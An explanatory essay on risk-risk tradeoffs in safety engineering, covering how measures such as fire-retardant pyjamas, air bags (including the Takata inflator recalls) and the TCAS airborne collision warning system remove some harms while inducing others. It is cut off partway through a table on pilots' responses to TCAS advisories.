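# Comparing total risk when safety engineering replaces old failures with new ones

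## How a safety measure can remove one failure and add another

Changing a product, procedure or rule to make it safer often introduces a new danger, which students of regulation call a risk-risk tradeoff. Children's pyjamas are a standard example. According to Whipple (1985), in *Redistributing Risk*, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission hurriedly adopted a rule in the early 1970s that made manufacturers treat children's pyjamas with Tris, a fire-retardant chemical. About five years passed before people began to worry that children were absorbing Tris through the skin and that it might give them cancer. The treatment protected children from fire, but whether it made them safer overall depended on how many burns it prevented, how many cancers it caused, and how serious those burns and cancers were.

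A failure mode is a particular way in which a system can go wrong and cause harm, such as fabric catching fire or a chemical passing through the skin. The target risk is the risk that a measure is meant to reduce, here burns. A countervailing risk is one that the measure itself creates or increases, here cancer. Both terms come from *Risk vs. Risk* (Graham and Wiener, 1995), a collection of case studies from the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis. The unresolved risk is the part of the target risk that remains after the measure is in place, since treated fabric can still burn. Induced risk is harm that the measure causes in situations that would have been safe without it, such as a cancer in a child whose pyjamas never came near a flame. To make risks comparable, analysts divide harm by exposure, which is the amount of use, such as miles driven or nights of sleep. They then compare the result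 with a benchmark, the existing level of risk, which for the pyjamas would be the burns suffered by children in untreated ones.

Doctors have dealt with this problem the longest, and they call injuries caused by care itself iatrogenic. *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998) reports that the Harvard Medical Practice Study examined more than 30,000 hospital records from New York State and found that 3.7% of hospital stays led to such an injury and 14% of the injuries were fatal. Extrapolated to the whole country, that came to more than 150,000 deaths a year, well above the toll of road and workplace accidents combined. This countervailing risk is very large, but it is not a reason to avoid hospitals, because the figure leaves out everyone whom treatment saved.

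### The basic sum

Once a measure is in place, the harm that people still suffer has two parts:

new risk = unresolved risk + induced risk

Dividing by the old risk gives the risk ratio:

risk ratio = new risk ÷ old risk

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technology kills 100 people a year. A redesign prevents 80 of those deaths and leaves the other 20, but it also kills 15 people a year who would have been unharmed under the old design. The new risk is 20 + 15 = 35 deaths a year, so the risk ratio is 35/100, or 0.35. A ratio below 1 means that the total risk per unit of use has fallen, which happens only if the measure removes more harm than it induces. This redesign would have to cause 80 new deaths a year to do as much harm as good. Aviation engineers calculate such ratios for aircraft collision warnings, and the same calculation applies to air bags, which have killed some of the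 people they were meant to protect.

The ratio doesn't show how many of the 35 deaths come from old failures and how many from new ones. A redesign that failed to prevent 35 of the old deaths but caused no new ones would also have a ratio of 0.35. Engineers would then have different problems to fix, and nobody could complain that the redesign had killed a person who would otherwise have lived.

Induced risk is hard to estimate because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Whipple cites a 1979 calculation by Stuart Black and Friedrich Niehaus, who used West German data to estimate that building and installing about $33 million worth of safety equipment caused the equivalent of one death. On that figure, any safety measure that costs more than $33 million per life saved increases total risk. But the workers who build the equipment would otherwise have done other work, which has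 its own dangers. Wiener corrects for this in the case of crews who clean up hazardous waste, counting as induced risk only the difference between the danger of the cleanup and the danger of the jobs they would otherwise have held. The same correction would raise the break-even cost above $33 million, perhaps far above.

The harm a safety measure removes is also easy to miss because it leaves no victims to count. When the US Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban sodium nitrite, a meat preservative, the early debate was about weak evidence that it caused cancer and whether people would eat grey meat. Strong evidence that nitrite prevents botulism got less attention. Whipple suspects, from what he admits are only a few cases, that people consider a measure's net effect when they can still picture the danger it prevents. They can picture the danger of driving without seat belts, and hardly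 anyone would ban seat belts for occasionally trapping someone in a burning car. Botulism and whooping cough seem remote because nitrites and vaccines prevent them.

Rascoff and Revesz, in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, point out that a measure can also reduce harms it wasn't aimed at. Stricter limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust were meant to reduce air pollution, but they also reduced accidental deaths and suicides from exhaust fumes. Side benefits like these should be subtracted from the new risk, and an analyst who counts only side harms will find against regulation too often. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, accepts that a full analysis includes both and notes that the 1995 book called for this. Lofstedt and Schlag (2016), in *Risk-risk tradeoffs*, still think the critics have a point, because the book's case studies dealt with side harms.

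### Rates and totals

Suppose people use the invented technology a million times a year. The old design kills 100 people per million uses, and the new one kills 35. If use then triples to three million, deaths reach 3 × 35 = 105 a year, more than before the redesign, even though each use is about a third as dangerous as it was.

The figure of 35 per million is a rate, harm divided by exposure. The figure of 105 is a total. A simple rule connects them:

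new total ÷ old total = risk ratio × growth in exposure

In the example, this is 0.35 × 3 = 1.05. The redesign keeps the yearly total below 100 as long as use grows by a factor of less than 1 ÷ 0.35, or about 2.9. Someone deciding whether to use the technology today needs the rate, while a health ministry planning for next year's casualties needs the total.

Sometimes the measure itself increases use. *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's review of *Risk vs. Risk*, describes Graham's chapter on American fuel-economy rules. Cars that burn less petrol cost less to run, so people drive them further, which cancels part of the intended saving.

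Whether the tripling in use made things worse depends on what the extra two million uses replaced. If people would otherwise have stayed safely at home, the redesign raised deaths from 100 to 105. If they would otherwise have used a rival technology that kills 100 people per million uses, there would have been 300 deaths without the redesign, so it prevented 195. Whipple quotes the lawyer Peter Huber's view that most new products substitute for old ones rather than simply adding to them. That may well be right on average, but growth in use is usually a mixture of substitution and addition, and the proportions can determine whether total deaths rise or fall.

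### Four kinds of tradeoff

Even a correct total leaves out who suffers the new harm and what kind of harm it is. Graham and Wiener sort tradeoffs by whether the countervailing risk is of the same type as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people.

| Kind | Type of harm | People harmed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Same | Same | The United States bans the sweetener cyclamate because of cancer, and consumers turn to saccharin, which animal tests also link to cancer. |
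| Risk substitution | Different | Same | A water supplier uses less chlorine to reduce cancer, and its customers catch more waterborne disease. |
| Risk transfer | Same | Different | A nuclear plant fits equipment that lowers the public's radiation dose, and the workers who install and monitor it receive a dose instead. |
| Risk transformation | Different | Different | A ban on asbestos brake linings protects people who work with asbestos from cancer, and less effective brakes kill motorists. |

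An offset is the easiest to assess because the analyst can count both risks in the same unit, such as cancers. Substitution requires a common scale, such as deaths or years of life lost. The choice of scale hardly matters in the chlorine case. Esty reports that the book's chapter on drinking water found that the extra disease would probably far outweigh any reduction in cancers.

When a safety measure moves risk from one group to another, knowing its effect on total risk may not settle whether to adopt it. Whipple describes a 1981 analysis of nine systems for controlling the effluent of nuclear plants, six of them in use in French reactors. For eight of the nine, the added radiation dose to workers was larger than the reduction in the public's dose, and for two of them it was 400 times larger. Judged by total dose alone, those eight systems should be rejected. Whipple does not draw that conclusion,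 because workers know about the risk, agree to it and are paid for it, on terms that people living near a plant never get. Ethics committees that review clinical trials go further and ask whether the benefits to each participant outweigh that participant's own risk. Regulators of industry mostly add up gains and losses across everyone, so they can approve a transfer of risk that would fail the committees' test.

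The grid also helps to explain why officials overlook countervailing risks. Rascoff and Revesz note that a harm of a different type often lies outside the field of the agency dealing with the target risk. Harm to different people is also easy to neglect, especially when it is spread thinly over a group with no voice in the decision.

### The dispute over how common tradeoffs are

Examples like those in the table circulate widely, and some may not be real. In *The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2008) searched the environmental and health literature for alleged tradeoffs. For each one, they asked why regulators had acted, why the new danger arose, how regulators could have avoided it, and whether the case was a good example of a tradeoff. Only a few were. In many cases, a safer alternative was available when regulators made their decision,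 and in some, the second danger never appeared. They concluded that worry about tradeoffs is not a reasonable argument against the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators may act against a plausible danger before the science is settled.

Graham and Wiener (2008) replied in *The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs*, a comment in the same journal, that the critics' own data contained many tradeoffs that deserved policymakers' attention, and that the critics had chosen and classified their cases badly. One dispute was over brake linings, where Hansen and colleagues had found too little evidence that replacing asbestos would cause road deaths. According to Lofstedt and Schlag, Graham and Wiener answered that the critics had passed over the longer discussion in the 1995 book and a 1991 federal court decision that examined the question at length. Hansen and Tickner (2008)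 responded in *Putting risk-risk tradeoffs in perspective*, and Graham and Wiener (2008) replied again in *Empirical evidence for risk-risk tradeoffs*.

Deaths among workers who clean up waste sites were another disputed case. The critics called this tradeoff hypothetical because there were no statistics on it, but researchers had published estimates of the risk in 1994 and 1997, and Wiener had cited both. An estimate is weaker evidence than a count of deaths, however, and Wiener himself had warned that the usual way of stating this risk exaggerates it.

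The two sides disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Hansen and colleagues want regulators to look for tradeoffs and reduce them. Wiener had written ten years earlier that some claimed tradeoffs were no doubt exaggerated, and that risk regulation over the previous three decades had almost certainly helped more than it had hurt. They differ mostly over how to classify a harm that better planning would have prevented. For example, after the epidemic of mad cow disease, regulators in England feared that reusable surgical instruments might spread the human form of the disease between tonsil patients, so they required single-use instruments. Lofstedt and Schlag report that several hundred patients then bled excessively and one died, and that the regulators reversed the decision in less than a year. Better instruments or a trial period might have avoided the harm, so Hansen and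 colleagues could fairly call it a planning failure, but harm caused by a safety measure counts toward total risk whether or not someone could have prevented it.

The critics' point about alternatives does matter for what to do next. Graham and Wiener describe a frontier, a curve showing the best available combinations of protection against two risks. Moving along the curve reduces one risk but increases the other. A better design moves the whole curve outwards and reduces both, as an air bag does if it adjusts its force to the person in the seat. They call this a risk-superior move, and it is much the same as the safer alternative that Hansen and colleagues accuse regulators of failing to look for. A risk ratio of 0.35 is therefore a reason to prefer the redesign to the old technology, but it does not justify giving up on preventing the 15 induced deaths.

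### Frequent small failures and rare large ones

*How Complex Systems Fail*, by the physician Richard Cook (1998), gives a reason to doubt that every kind of harm can always be treated as a steady yearly number, as the sum so far has done. Layers of defence, including backup equipment, training and procedures, protect hospitals, transport networks and power systems. One small fault seldom gets through all the layers, so a catastrophe needs several faults to coincide. Because accidents are rare, the people who run these systems focus on frequent minor failures and bring in new technology to eliminate them. Cook claims that the technology often creates new ways for much rarer and larger failures to happen, and that it is not unusual for these to do more damage than the failures it eliminated.

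Whipple cites Gilbert White's study of natural hazards, which found that American dam building had encouraged people to settle on flood plains. The dams held back most floods, but the few that got past them did more damage than floods had done before the programme began.

Cook gives several reasons why people fail to foresee such failures. They introduce a technology for its benefits and mostly watch for those. The faults that later combine to cause an accident look minor because each is harmless alone. Large accidents are also rare, so operators may change the system several more times before one happens, which makes it hard to tell how much the original technology contributed. Repairs made after an accident can make the problem worse, since they usually make the system more complex and tie its parts more closely together.

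Suppose the redesigned technology, which otherwise causes 35 deaths a year, also has a 2% chance each year of an accident that kills 5,000 people. The accident risk adds an average of 100 deaths a year, so the true risk ratio is 1.35 and the redesign has made things worse. Yet the chance of ten years passing without the accident is 0.98^10, or about 82%, so most analysts who looked at a ten-year record would report a ratio of 0.35, far below the true one. Risk from rare events that cause very large harm is called tail risk, and a short record provides little information about it.

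One source of tail risk is common-cause failure, in which one fault makes many units fail at the same time. Suppose 1,000 machines each have a one-in-1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, about one breaks down each day and a repair crew can cope. If they all run the same faulty program, nothing may happen for years and then all 1,000 stop together, even though the average number of failures is the same. A shared fault also makes backups less effective. Two devices with those odds fail together one day in a million if they are independent, compared with one day in 1,000 if they share the fault.

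Cook's claim is a generalisation from experience. The treatise contains no count of how many technologies have or have not followed the pattern, and a redesign can also remove rare large failures along with the small ones. The claim needs testing against particular technologies. Power stations have a long record of how often accidents happen and how large they are. Driverless cars have a much shorter record, and a fault shared by a whole fleet may not yet have had time to appear in it.

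## Air bags: thousands of people saved and hundreds killed

An air bag is a fabric cushion that inflates between a front-seat occupant and the steering wheel or dashboard during a crash. The risk it creates is unusually well documented because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, investigated deaths that air bags had caused and estimated how many deaths they had prevented.

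### Why early bags inflated so forcefully

In 1984, when the US government issued the rule that led to air bags, only about one in eight occupants wore a seat belt, and regulators wanted to protect the rest. To satisfy the rule, a manufacturer had to crash a car into a rigid barrier at 30 mph with unbelted dummies in the front seats and keep the forces on the dummies below set limits.

Kahane (2006), in *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags*, explains why the bags had to inflate so quickly and forcefully. For about 50 milliseconds after the bumper hits the barrier, the occupants stay in their seats. Over the next 50 to 75 milliseconds, the passenger compartment comes to a stop, while anyone without a belt keeps moving at nearly 30 mph. The bag therefore has to be full within about 50 milliseconds of impact. To burst through its cover and fill that quickly, it needs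 much higher pressure at the start than at the end. Small cars stop more abruptly than large ones, so their bags had even less time to fill.

An air bag can fatally injure the head or neck of someone within two or three inches of its cover, because it hits them as it bursts out. Someone sitting in the normal position meets the bag after it has filled. An infant in a rear-facing seat is always within the dangerous distance. Older children without belts slid that close when the driver braked before the crash, because a small child slides forward easily and usually cannot brace against the floor. Short drivers often sat close to the wheel.

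These deaths did not surprise engineers. Car manufacturers had raised the possibility in 1969, at NHTSA's first public meeting on automatic restraints, but the agency underestimated the problem. In 1980 it predicted that air bags would, on balance, give small children substantial protection, and in a May 1995 press release it still promised excellent protection for most children.

### Drivers, passengers and children

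NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection*, a January 1997 proposal for gentler air bags, contains the first detailed tally of deaths and lives saved, covering the period up to November 1996.

| Seat | Lives saved (estimate) | People killed by bags | Saved for each person killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 1,500 | 19 | 79 |
| Front passenger | 164 | 33 | 5 |
| Both | 1,664 | 52 | 32 |

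The pooled ratio of 32 to 1 mostly describes drivers, because every moving car has a driver, while the passenger seat is often empty and passenger bags came into use later. On the passenger side the ratio was only 5 to 1, and that figure combines two groups with opposite results. Of the 33 passengers killed, 32 were children. A few months earlier, Kahane (1996) had estimated in *Fatality Reduction by Air Bags* that passenger bags saved 88 people through 1995, all aged 13 or over. In the same period bags had apparently killed 14 children, and his preliminary analyses suggested that children were more likely to die with a passenger bag than without one.

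The problem was also about to grow, because most cars on the road did not yet have passenger air bags. NHTSA projected that if every car and light truck had 1996-style air bags, and nobody changed their habits, the bags would save 3,041 people a year and kill 153, including 128 children.

Investigators counted the deaths in the table case by case, from medical records and damage inside the vehicle, but Kahane had to infer the number of lives saved. He did this partly by comparing driver and passenger deaths in cars with a bag on only one side, and partly by comparing frontal crashes, where bags help, with other crashes, where they mostly do not. By both methods, he estimated that a driver's bag cut the risk of death by about 11%, so for every 89 drivers who died in cars with bags, about 11 more would have died without the bags. He estimated that bags saved 1,136 lives from 1986 to 1995, with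 a margin of error from 692 to 1,622. Even the low figure far exceeded the number of people known to have been killed by bags.

The totals looked even better by 2006. Kahane reported 16,905 lives saved through 2004 and 264 people killed by the end of 2005, or 64 saved for each person killed. But the count of lives saved covers only drivers and passengers aged 13 or over, while 166 of the 264 dead were children under 13, so the ratio is almost useless for judging whether air bags made children safer.

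Kahane looked at the 351 children who died in frontal crashes from 1990 to 2003 in seats with first-generation air bags. Investigators blamed the bag for 146 deaths, in low- or moderate-speed crashes that the child would otherwise have survived. A few of the 146 happened on private property and are not counted in the 351. Among drivers, bags caused 78 of 29,361 frontal-crash deaths, or about a quarter of one per cent. NHTSA reviewed child deaths more thoroughly than adult ones, so it may have missed some drivers killed by bags, though hardly enough to close the gap.

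Even 146 deaths might have been worth accepting if bags had saved more children than that, but first-generation passenger bags raised children's risk of dying in a frontal crash by 47%, with a margin of error from 17% to 85%. Kahane could use driver deaths to gauge crash severity because many car models had a driver's bag for several years before they had a passenger's bag. In frontal crashes that killed the driver, a child in the front seat or both, 270 children and 297 drivers died in cars without a passenger bag, a ratio of 0.91. In cars with a first-generation passenger bag, 348 children and 261 drivers died, a ratio of 1.33, which is 1.47 times as high.

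These deaths divide roughly into unresolved and induced risk. If the 351 deaths were 1.47 times the number expected without air bags, about 239 children would have died without them. Of the 351 children who died, 205 died from causes other than the bag. On these figures, the bags saved about 34 children and killed 146. The margin of error allows the number saved to be anywhere from zero to about 95, still well below 146.

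First-generation bags roughly tripled the risk for infants and more than doubled it for children aged one to five, but halved it for those aged 11 and 12. The most vulnerable drivers Kahane could identify were unbelted women aged 70 or over and no taller than 5 feet 3 inches. Bags caused about 4% of these women's frontal-crash deaths, compared with 42% for children as a whole.

### The redesign of 1998 and 1999

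The obvious remedy was to put less propellant in the inflator, which produces the gas. In 1995 Ford told NHTSA that it would be difficult or impossible to make bags gentler and still pass the unbelted barrier test. The American manufacturers' association then asked for the option of a sled test, in which the vehicle hits nothing and engineers apply a standard deceleration lasting 125 milliseconds. Large cars of the 1970s slowed at about that rate in a barrier crash. Typical cars of the 1990s stopped more abruptly, so a weaker bag could pass the new test.

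A weaker bag might let a heavy, unbelted adult push through it and hit the steering column or dashboard. In its proposal, NHTSA estimated that the sled test could lead to 221 to 650 more deaths a year among unbelted drivers and 115 to 336 more among unbelted passengers once all vehicles had bags. It would also save up to 83 of the 90 forward-facing children whom bags would otherwise kill each year, along with an uncertain number of infants and belted adults. The manufacturers instead expected no more than eight additional deaths a year among large adults, and expected the change to save between 30 and 200 small adults.

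NHTSA thought the change could well have a positive net effect, but it was prepared to go ahead even if the change caused more deaths than it prevented. Its first reason was that a safety device should not kill significant numbers of people who would otherwise have escaped serious harm, which is in effect a limit on harm to a particular group. Its second was that an unbelted adult could remove most of the danger by buckling up, whereas a small child depends on other people's decisions. The agency was deliberately transferring risk from children to unbelted adults, who were breaking the law in 49 states. It meant this to last only until manufacturers could fit air bags that adjusted to the occupant.

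NHTSA had lowered its forecast to a 0.3% to 2.8% rise in deaths among correctly seated adults by the time it allowed the sled test in March 1997. Manufacturers switched quickly, and about 99% of new vehicles were using the sled test by the start of the 1999 model year. They cut peak pressure fairly modestly, by an average of 13%. Many also changed the type of inflator, and over the 1990s they had gradually reduced how far bags extended towards the occupant. Kahane's comparison therefore measures the combined effect of these changes, not just the effect of using less propellant.

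Here are his figures for children aged 12 or under whom bags killed in crashes they should have survived:

| Type of bag and years | Deaths | Vehicle-years (millions) | Deaths per billion vehicle-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, 1990–1997 | 65 | 73 | 886.7 |
| First generation, 1998–2003 | 75 | 213 | 353.0 |
| Sled-certified, 1998–2003 | 15 | 244 | 61.6 |

The last two rows cover the same years, when parents had heard the same warnings, so the 83% drop from 353.0 to 61.6 is the best estimate of the redesign's effect. It was nearly twice the 44% drop that NHTSA had predicted. In passenger cars alone the drop was 78%, so a shift towards other kinds of vehicle cannot explain most of the overall drop.

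The first two rows compare the same generation of bags before and after a public campaign to move children to the back seat. That rate fell by 60%. It is measured per vehicle-year, not per hour that children spend in front seats, so it falls when children move to the back. Crash records from three states confirm that they did. Between 1995 and 2001, the share of children aged three or under who rode in front fell from 26% to 8%, but among those aged 8 to 12 it fell only from 39% to 35%.

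The rate fell by 93% from the first row to the last. The change in seating reduced it to 40% of the original rate, and the redesign reduced it to 17% of that, or 7% of the original. Engineering accounts for only part of the decline, because parents made the change in seating.

Air bags still gave small children little protection after most of the deaths they caused had been eliminated. The next table shows the ratio of child deaths to driver deaths in the same frontal crashes. There are too few infants for a useful comparison.

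| Child's age | No passenger bag | First-generation bag | Sled-certified bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.98 | 2.25 | 0.94 |
| 6–10 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 11–12 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

Children up to age ten were about as safe with a redesigned air bag as with none. That was a large improvement on the first generation, but it also explains why NHTSA kept telling parents to put children in the back seat.

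Kahane found no significant change for adults. The central estimate for drivers was no change in deaths, with a margin of error from 5% fewer to 4% more. The estimate for passengers aged 13 or over was 5% fewer deaths, and unbelted drivers, whom NHTSA had worried about most, had a 5% higher risk. Both of these differences could be due to chance.

These results are reassuring but don't settle whether the redesign reduced total deaths. NHTSA's final forecast of 0.3% to 2.8% more adult deaths fits inside the margin of error for drivers. Because so many more adults than children die in frontal crashes, even a very small percentage change in adult deaths matters. One per cent of the 29,361 driver deaths mentioned earlier is about 290, twice the number of children killed by first-generation bags in the same period. The data are too imprecise to detect a loss or gain of that size. *An Overview of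 Frontal Air Bag Performance* (2008), a summary of an expert panel's work, likewise found no sign of the predicted overall loss but could not rule out a somewhat higher risk of death for some unbelted drivers in 1998 and 1999 models. The case for the redesign is therefore stronger on NHTSA's own grounds, that bags should stop killing children, than as a claim that it reduced total deaths.

Some pickup trucks have no back seat to move a child to, so NHTSA let manufacturers fit a switch that turns off the passenger air bag. The switch created a small tradeoff of its own because drivers often set it wrong. In a 2000 survey, drivers had left the bag on for 70% of passengers aged 11 or 12, against NHTSA's advice, and had turned it off for 56% of those aged 70 or over, who should have had it on.

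Advanced air bags, which manufacturers phased in from 2003, use seat sensors to prevent the bag from inflating, or make it inflate less forcefully, when a child is in the seat. They are the risk-superior move that Graham and Wiener had in mind, since they don't reduce protection for adults. *Special Crash Investigations*, a January 2010 NHTSA report, put the totals at 27,022 people saved by mid-2008 and more than 290 killed since 1990. Investigators had confirmed only one death from a bag's force in 2008, and no such deaths among children in vehicles from the 2004 model year onwards. NHTSA stopped publishing the count regularly because it was so close to zero.

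### Takata's inflators

By then people had begun to die from a different fault in the same device. Takata, a Japanese supplier, had filled tens of millions of inflators with a propellant based on ammonium nitrate, which is cheap and burns almost entirely to gas, so an inflator can be smaller and lighter than one filled with sodium azide, the traditional propellant. But according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, humidity and fluctuating high temperatures degrade ammonium nitrate over the years until it burns too quickly. Even a minor crash can then build up enough pressure to burst the metal inflator and throw fragments into the car.

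NHTSA has confirmed 28 deaths in the United States and lists at least 400 alleged injuries, with about 67 million air bags under recall. The American death toll was still at least 28 in November 2026, according to *Honda, Toyota recall 1.6 million vehicles over Takata airbag rupture risk* (The Business Times). *U.S. Confirms Another Honda Death from Faulty Air Bag* (Claims Journal, 2022) reported more than 30 deaths worldwide in December 2022, when the American count was 23. Confirmation can take years. The 28th American death happened in Alabama in 2018, but NHTSA confirmed it only in 2024, after Honda supplied new information (Claims Journal, 2024).

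The danger from excessive force became apparent within a few years of air bags becoming common, and it depended on where a person sat. Takata's fault depends on the car's age and the climate where it is kept, so even a careful study of new cars would have missed it. NHTSA counts Takata deaths from 2009, a year before it declared the excessive-force problem nearly solved, but it did not open a formal investigation until June 2014. Vehicles from about two dozen manufacturers shared the fault, which created the conditions for a common-cause failure. The inflators did not all burst together only because each needed a crash to trigger it. That spread the deaths over many years and gave manufacturers time to replace the parts.

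Replacement has been slow. In May 2023 an inflator killed the owner of a 2003 Dodge Ram eight years after the truck's recall. The manufacturer had sent six notices to the owner's address, according to The Detroit News' *NHTSA confirms 26th US Takata air bag death* (2023), and roughly 84,000 of the same trucks were still unrepaired.

The recalls are also spreading to inflators that once seemed safe. All 28 American deaths involved inflators without a drying agent, a material that absorbs moisture. In November 2026, Honda and Toyota recalled about 1.6 million vehicles whose inflators do contain one, after tests and computer models showed early signs that the propellant might be degrading. None of these inflators had ruptured before the recall.

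Air bags have saved more than 27,000 lives, so 28 deaths barely change the overall ratio. But the risk for someone with an old car in a hot, humid place may be far above the average. El Cronista's *Takata recall warning* reports that NHTSA tells owners of certain 2001 to 2003 Hondas and Acuras to drive them only to the dealer for the repair.

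## Collision warnings in aircraft: counting the collisions a system causes

Engineers assess collision warnings for aircraft by simulating the same encounter between two aircraft with and without the warning system. They record which near collisions the system prevents, which it fails to prevent and which it causes. Kahane had to infer how many people air bags saved, because a real car crash can't be repeated with and without the bag.

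All large airliners must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a last resort for when air traffic control has failed to keep aircraft apart. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, trace the idea to a collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon in the 1950s. Congress required such a system in 1987, a year after a collision near Cerritos, California, and the first commercial units flew in 1990. Much of the safety analysis comes from Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that also helped develop TCAS.

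### How TCAS chooses who climbs

Once a second, TCAS sends a radio signal that prompts nearby aircraft to reply. The replies come from transponders, devices that most aircraft carry for air traffic control, and they normally include the aircraft's altitude. TCAS uses the time a reply takes to arrive to calculate the other aircraft's distance, and uses successive replies to calculate the closing speed. It cannot detect aircraft that lack a working transponder, such as some gliders.

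It then estimates how long the two aircraft have until they are closest:

time to closest approach = distance ÷ closing speed

Two airliners 12 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots would meet in 12/900 of an hour, or 48 seconds. According to the FAA, the American aviation regulator, that is when TCAS alerts crews flying between 20,000 and 42,000 feet to the other aircraft, so that they can start looking for it. At 35 seconds, when the airliners are 8.75 nautical miles apart, it tells the crew to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. This instruction, called a resolution advisory, may come only 15 seconds ahead near the ground. TCAS also checks that the aircraft will be close in altitude. It uses fixed distances for aircraft that are closing slowly, because two aircraft flying almost side by side could drift dangerously near each other while the calculated time was still long.

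TCAS chooses between climbing and descending by projecting both manoeuvres. It assumes that the pilot will react after five seconds and then accelerate at 0.25 g to a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute, while the other aircraft continues in a straight line. It picks the direction that leaves more space between the aircraft at their closest point, and then the gentlest manoeuvre that leaves enough space. An aircraft that is already descending, for example, may only need to descend more slowly. TCAS never advises a turn, because it cannot measure the other aircraft's bearing accurately enough.

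If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one crew climbs and the other descends. If both units choose "climb" at the same moment, the aircraft with the lower identification number has priority and the other switches to "descend". The pilots then fly the manoeuvre by hand.

### Running the same encounter twice

Airliners collide in mid-air only about once in 100 million flight hours, which is too rare for engineers to compare versions of TCAS by counting accidents. They instead count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. At that range only chance prevents a collision, and analysts usually assume that one in ten of these encounters ends in one.

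For Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, the starting point was nine months of American radar data, covering 24 million flight hours and 393,077 encounters. Lincoln Laboratory had turned these into a statistical model that generates realistic new ones. The researchers drew 500,000 encounters from the model and simulated each of them with and without TCAS. Every encounter then had one of four outcomes:

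| | Near collision with TCAS | No near collision with TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| **Near collision without TCAS** | Unresolved | Resolved |
| **No near collision without TCAS** | Induced | Safe either way |

About 0.31% of encounters ended in a near collision when neither aircraft had TCAS. The next table gives the near collisions with TCAS as a percentage of those without it, so the last column is the risk ratio.

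| Crews' response | TCAS version | Unresolved | Induced | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 7.0 | 1.30% | 0.31% | 1.61% |
| Both comply | 7.1 | 1.28% | 0.31% | 1.59% |
| One ignores TCAS | 7.0 | 5.36% | 4.49% | 9.85% |
| One ignores TCAS | 7.1 | 5.34% | 4.27% | 9.61% |

Without TCAS, about 3,100 in a million encounters would end in a near collision. With version 7.0 and both crews following its instructions, about 40 of those would still happen, and TCAS would cause about 10 new ones.

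Those 10 come from roughly 997,000 encounters that would have been safe, so TCAS turns about one safe encounter in 100,000 into a near collision. The rate has to be that low because safe encounters outnumber dangerous ones by more than 300 to one. At one in 325, TCAS would cause as many near collisions as it prevented. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, more than 80% of TCAS alerts happen when the aircraft are intentionally and safely separated. Making TCAS more sensitive to catch the last 40 near collisions would mostly add manoeuvres to encounters of this kind.

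When one crew ignores its advisory, the unresolved part of the risk roughly quadruples, but the induced part rises about 14-fold and makes up nearly half of the remaining risk. The crew that complies has left its original path, and the other aircraft may be moving the same way. Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, in *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic*, add that TCAS is not always to blame for risk counted as induced. An error in a reported altitude can produce a near collision even when TCAS has increased the separation.

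These ratios also depend on the traffic. In a model of European encounters, version 7.0 had a risk ratio of 2.0% if both crews complied and 23.1% if one did not. Aircraft in the European model were more often climbing or descending, which makes their paths harder to predict. But encounters in the American model were seven times as frequent per flight hour, so American aircraft had about six times as many near collisions per hour despite the lower risk ratio.

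### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 carrying 69 people to Barcelona and a DHL Boeing 757 with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany on crossing paths. Both planes had working TCAS units. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* gives a second-by-second account.

A single controller in Zurich was handling the whole area. He kept moving to a second screen ten feet away to deal with a late arrival at another airport. Technicians had shut off his visual conflict alert and the main telephone line for maintenance, and someone had programmed the backup line incorrectly. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger and called three times without getting through.

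Forty-three seconds before the collision, the Zurich controller noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb, but the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down, and they kept descending. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and descended too. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people.

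Both crews were following their training. The Tupolev's manual described controllers' instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional one, while the Boeing operator's manual required crews to follow an advisory. German investigators blamed the late instruction and the decision to descend against the advisory, but also incomplete and partly contradictory international rules and manuals.

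This was probably an induced collision, as defined above. Without TCAS, the Boeing's crew would have had no reason to leave 36,000 feet, and the Tupolev, already descending on the controller's instruction, would have passed about 1,000 feet below. But TCAS would almost certainly have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed its instructions.

### Why TCAS did not change its mind

Version 7.0 could reverse its advisories during an encounter between two TCAS aircraft. If it had told the Tupolev to descend and the Boeing to climb, both crews would probably have complied, since the Tupolev was already descending and the Boeing's crew had followed TCAS from the start. But reversals are also risky, because only seconds remain and a needless one can bring the aircraft closer together. So the designers allowed a reversal only if the aircraft with priority triggered it, the current advisory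 would fail, the opposite one would work, and the aircraft were at least 100 feet apart vertically.

The Tupolev had priority. Its unit kept projecting the path the aircraft would follow if the crew were climbing, and that path had enough separation until the last few seconds. The projection was useless because the crew was descending. Kuchar and Drumm found that giving the Boeing priority would probably not have helped either, because the two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other's altitude throughout the descent.

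Simulations had already predicted the fault early in 2000, according to *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010), a study for EUROCONTROL, the organisation that coordinates European air traffic. In 2001 the fault contributed to a near collision between two Japanese airliners that injured people on board.

The designers' assumption that crews obey also turned out to be a poor description of ordinary flying. Lincoln Laboratory recorded TCAS advisories around Boston from June 2005 to January 2006 and compared pilots' responses to climb advisories with the response that TCAS expects:

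| Response to a climb advisory | Share |
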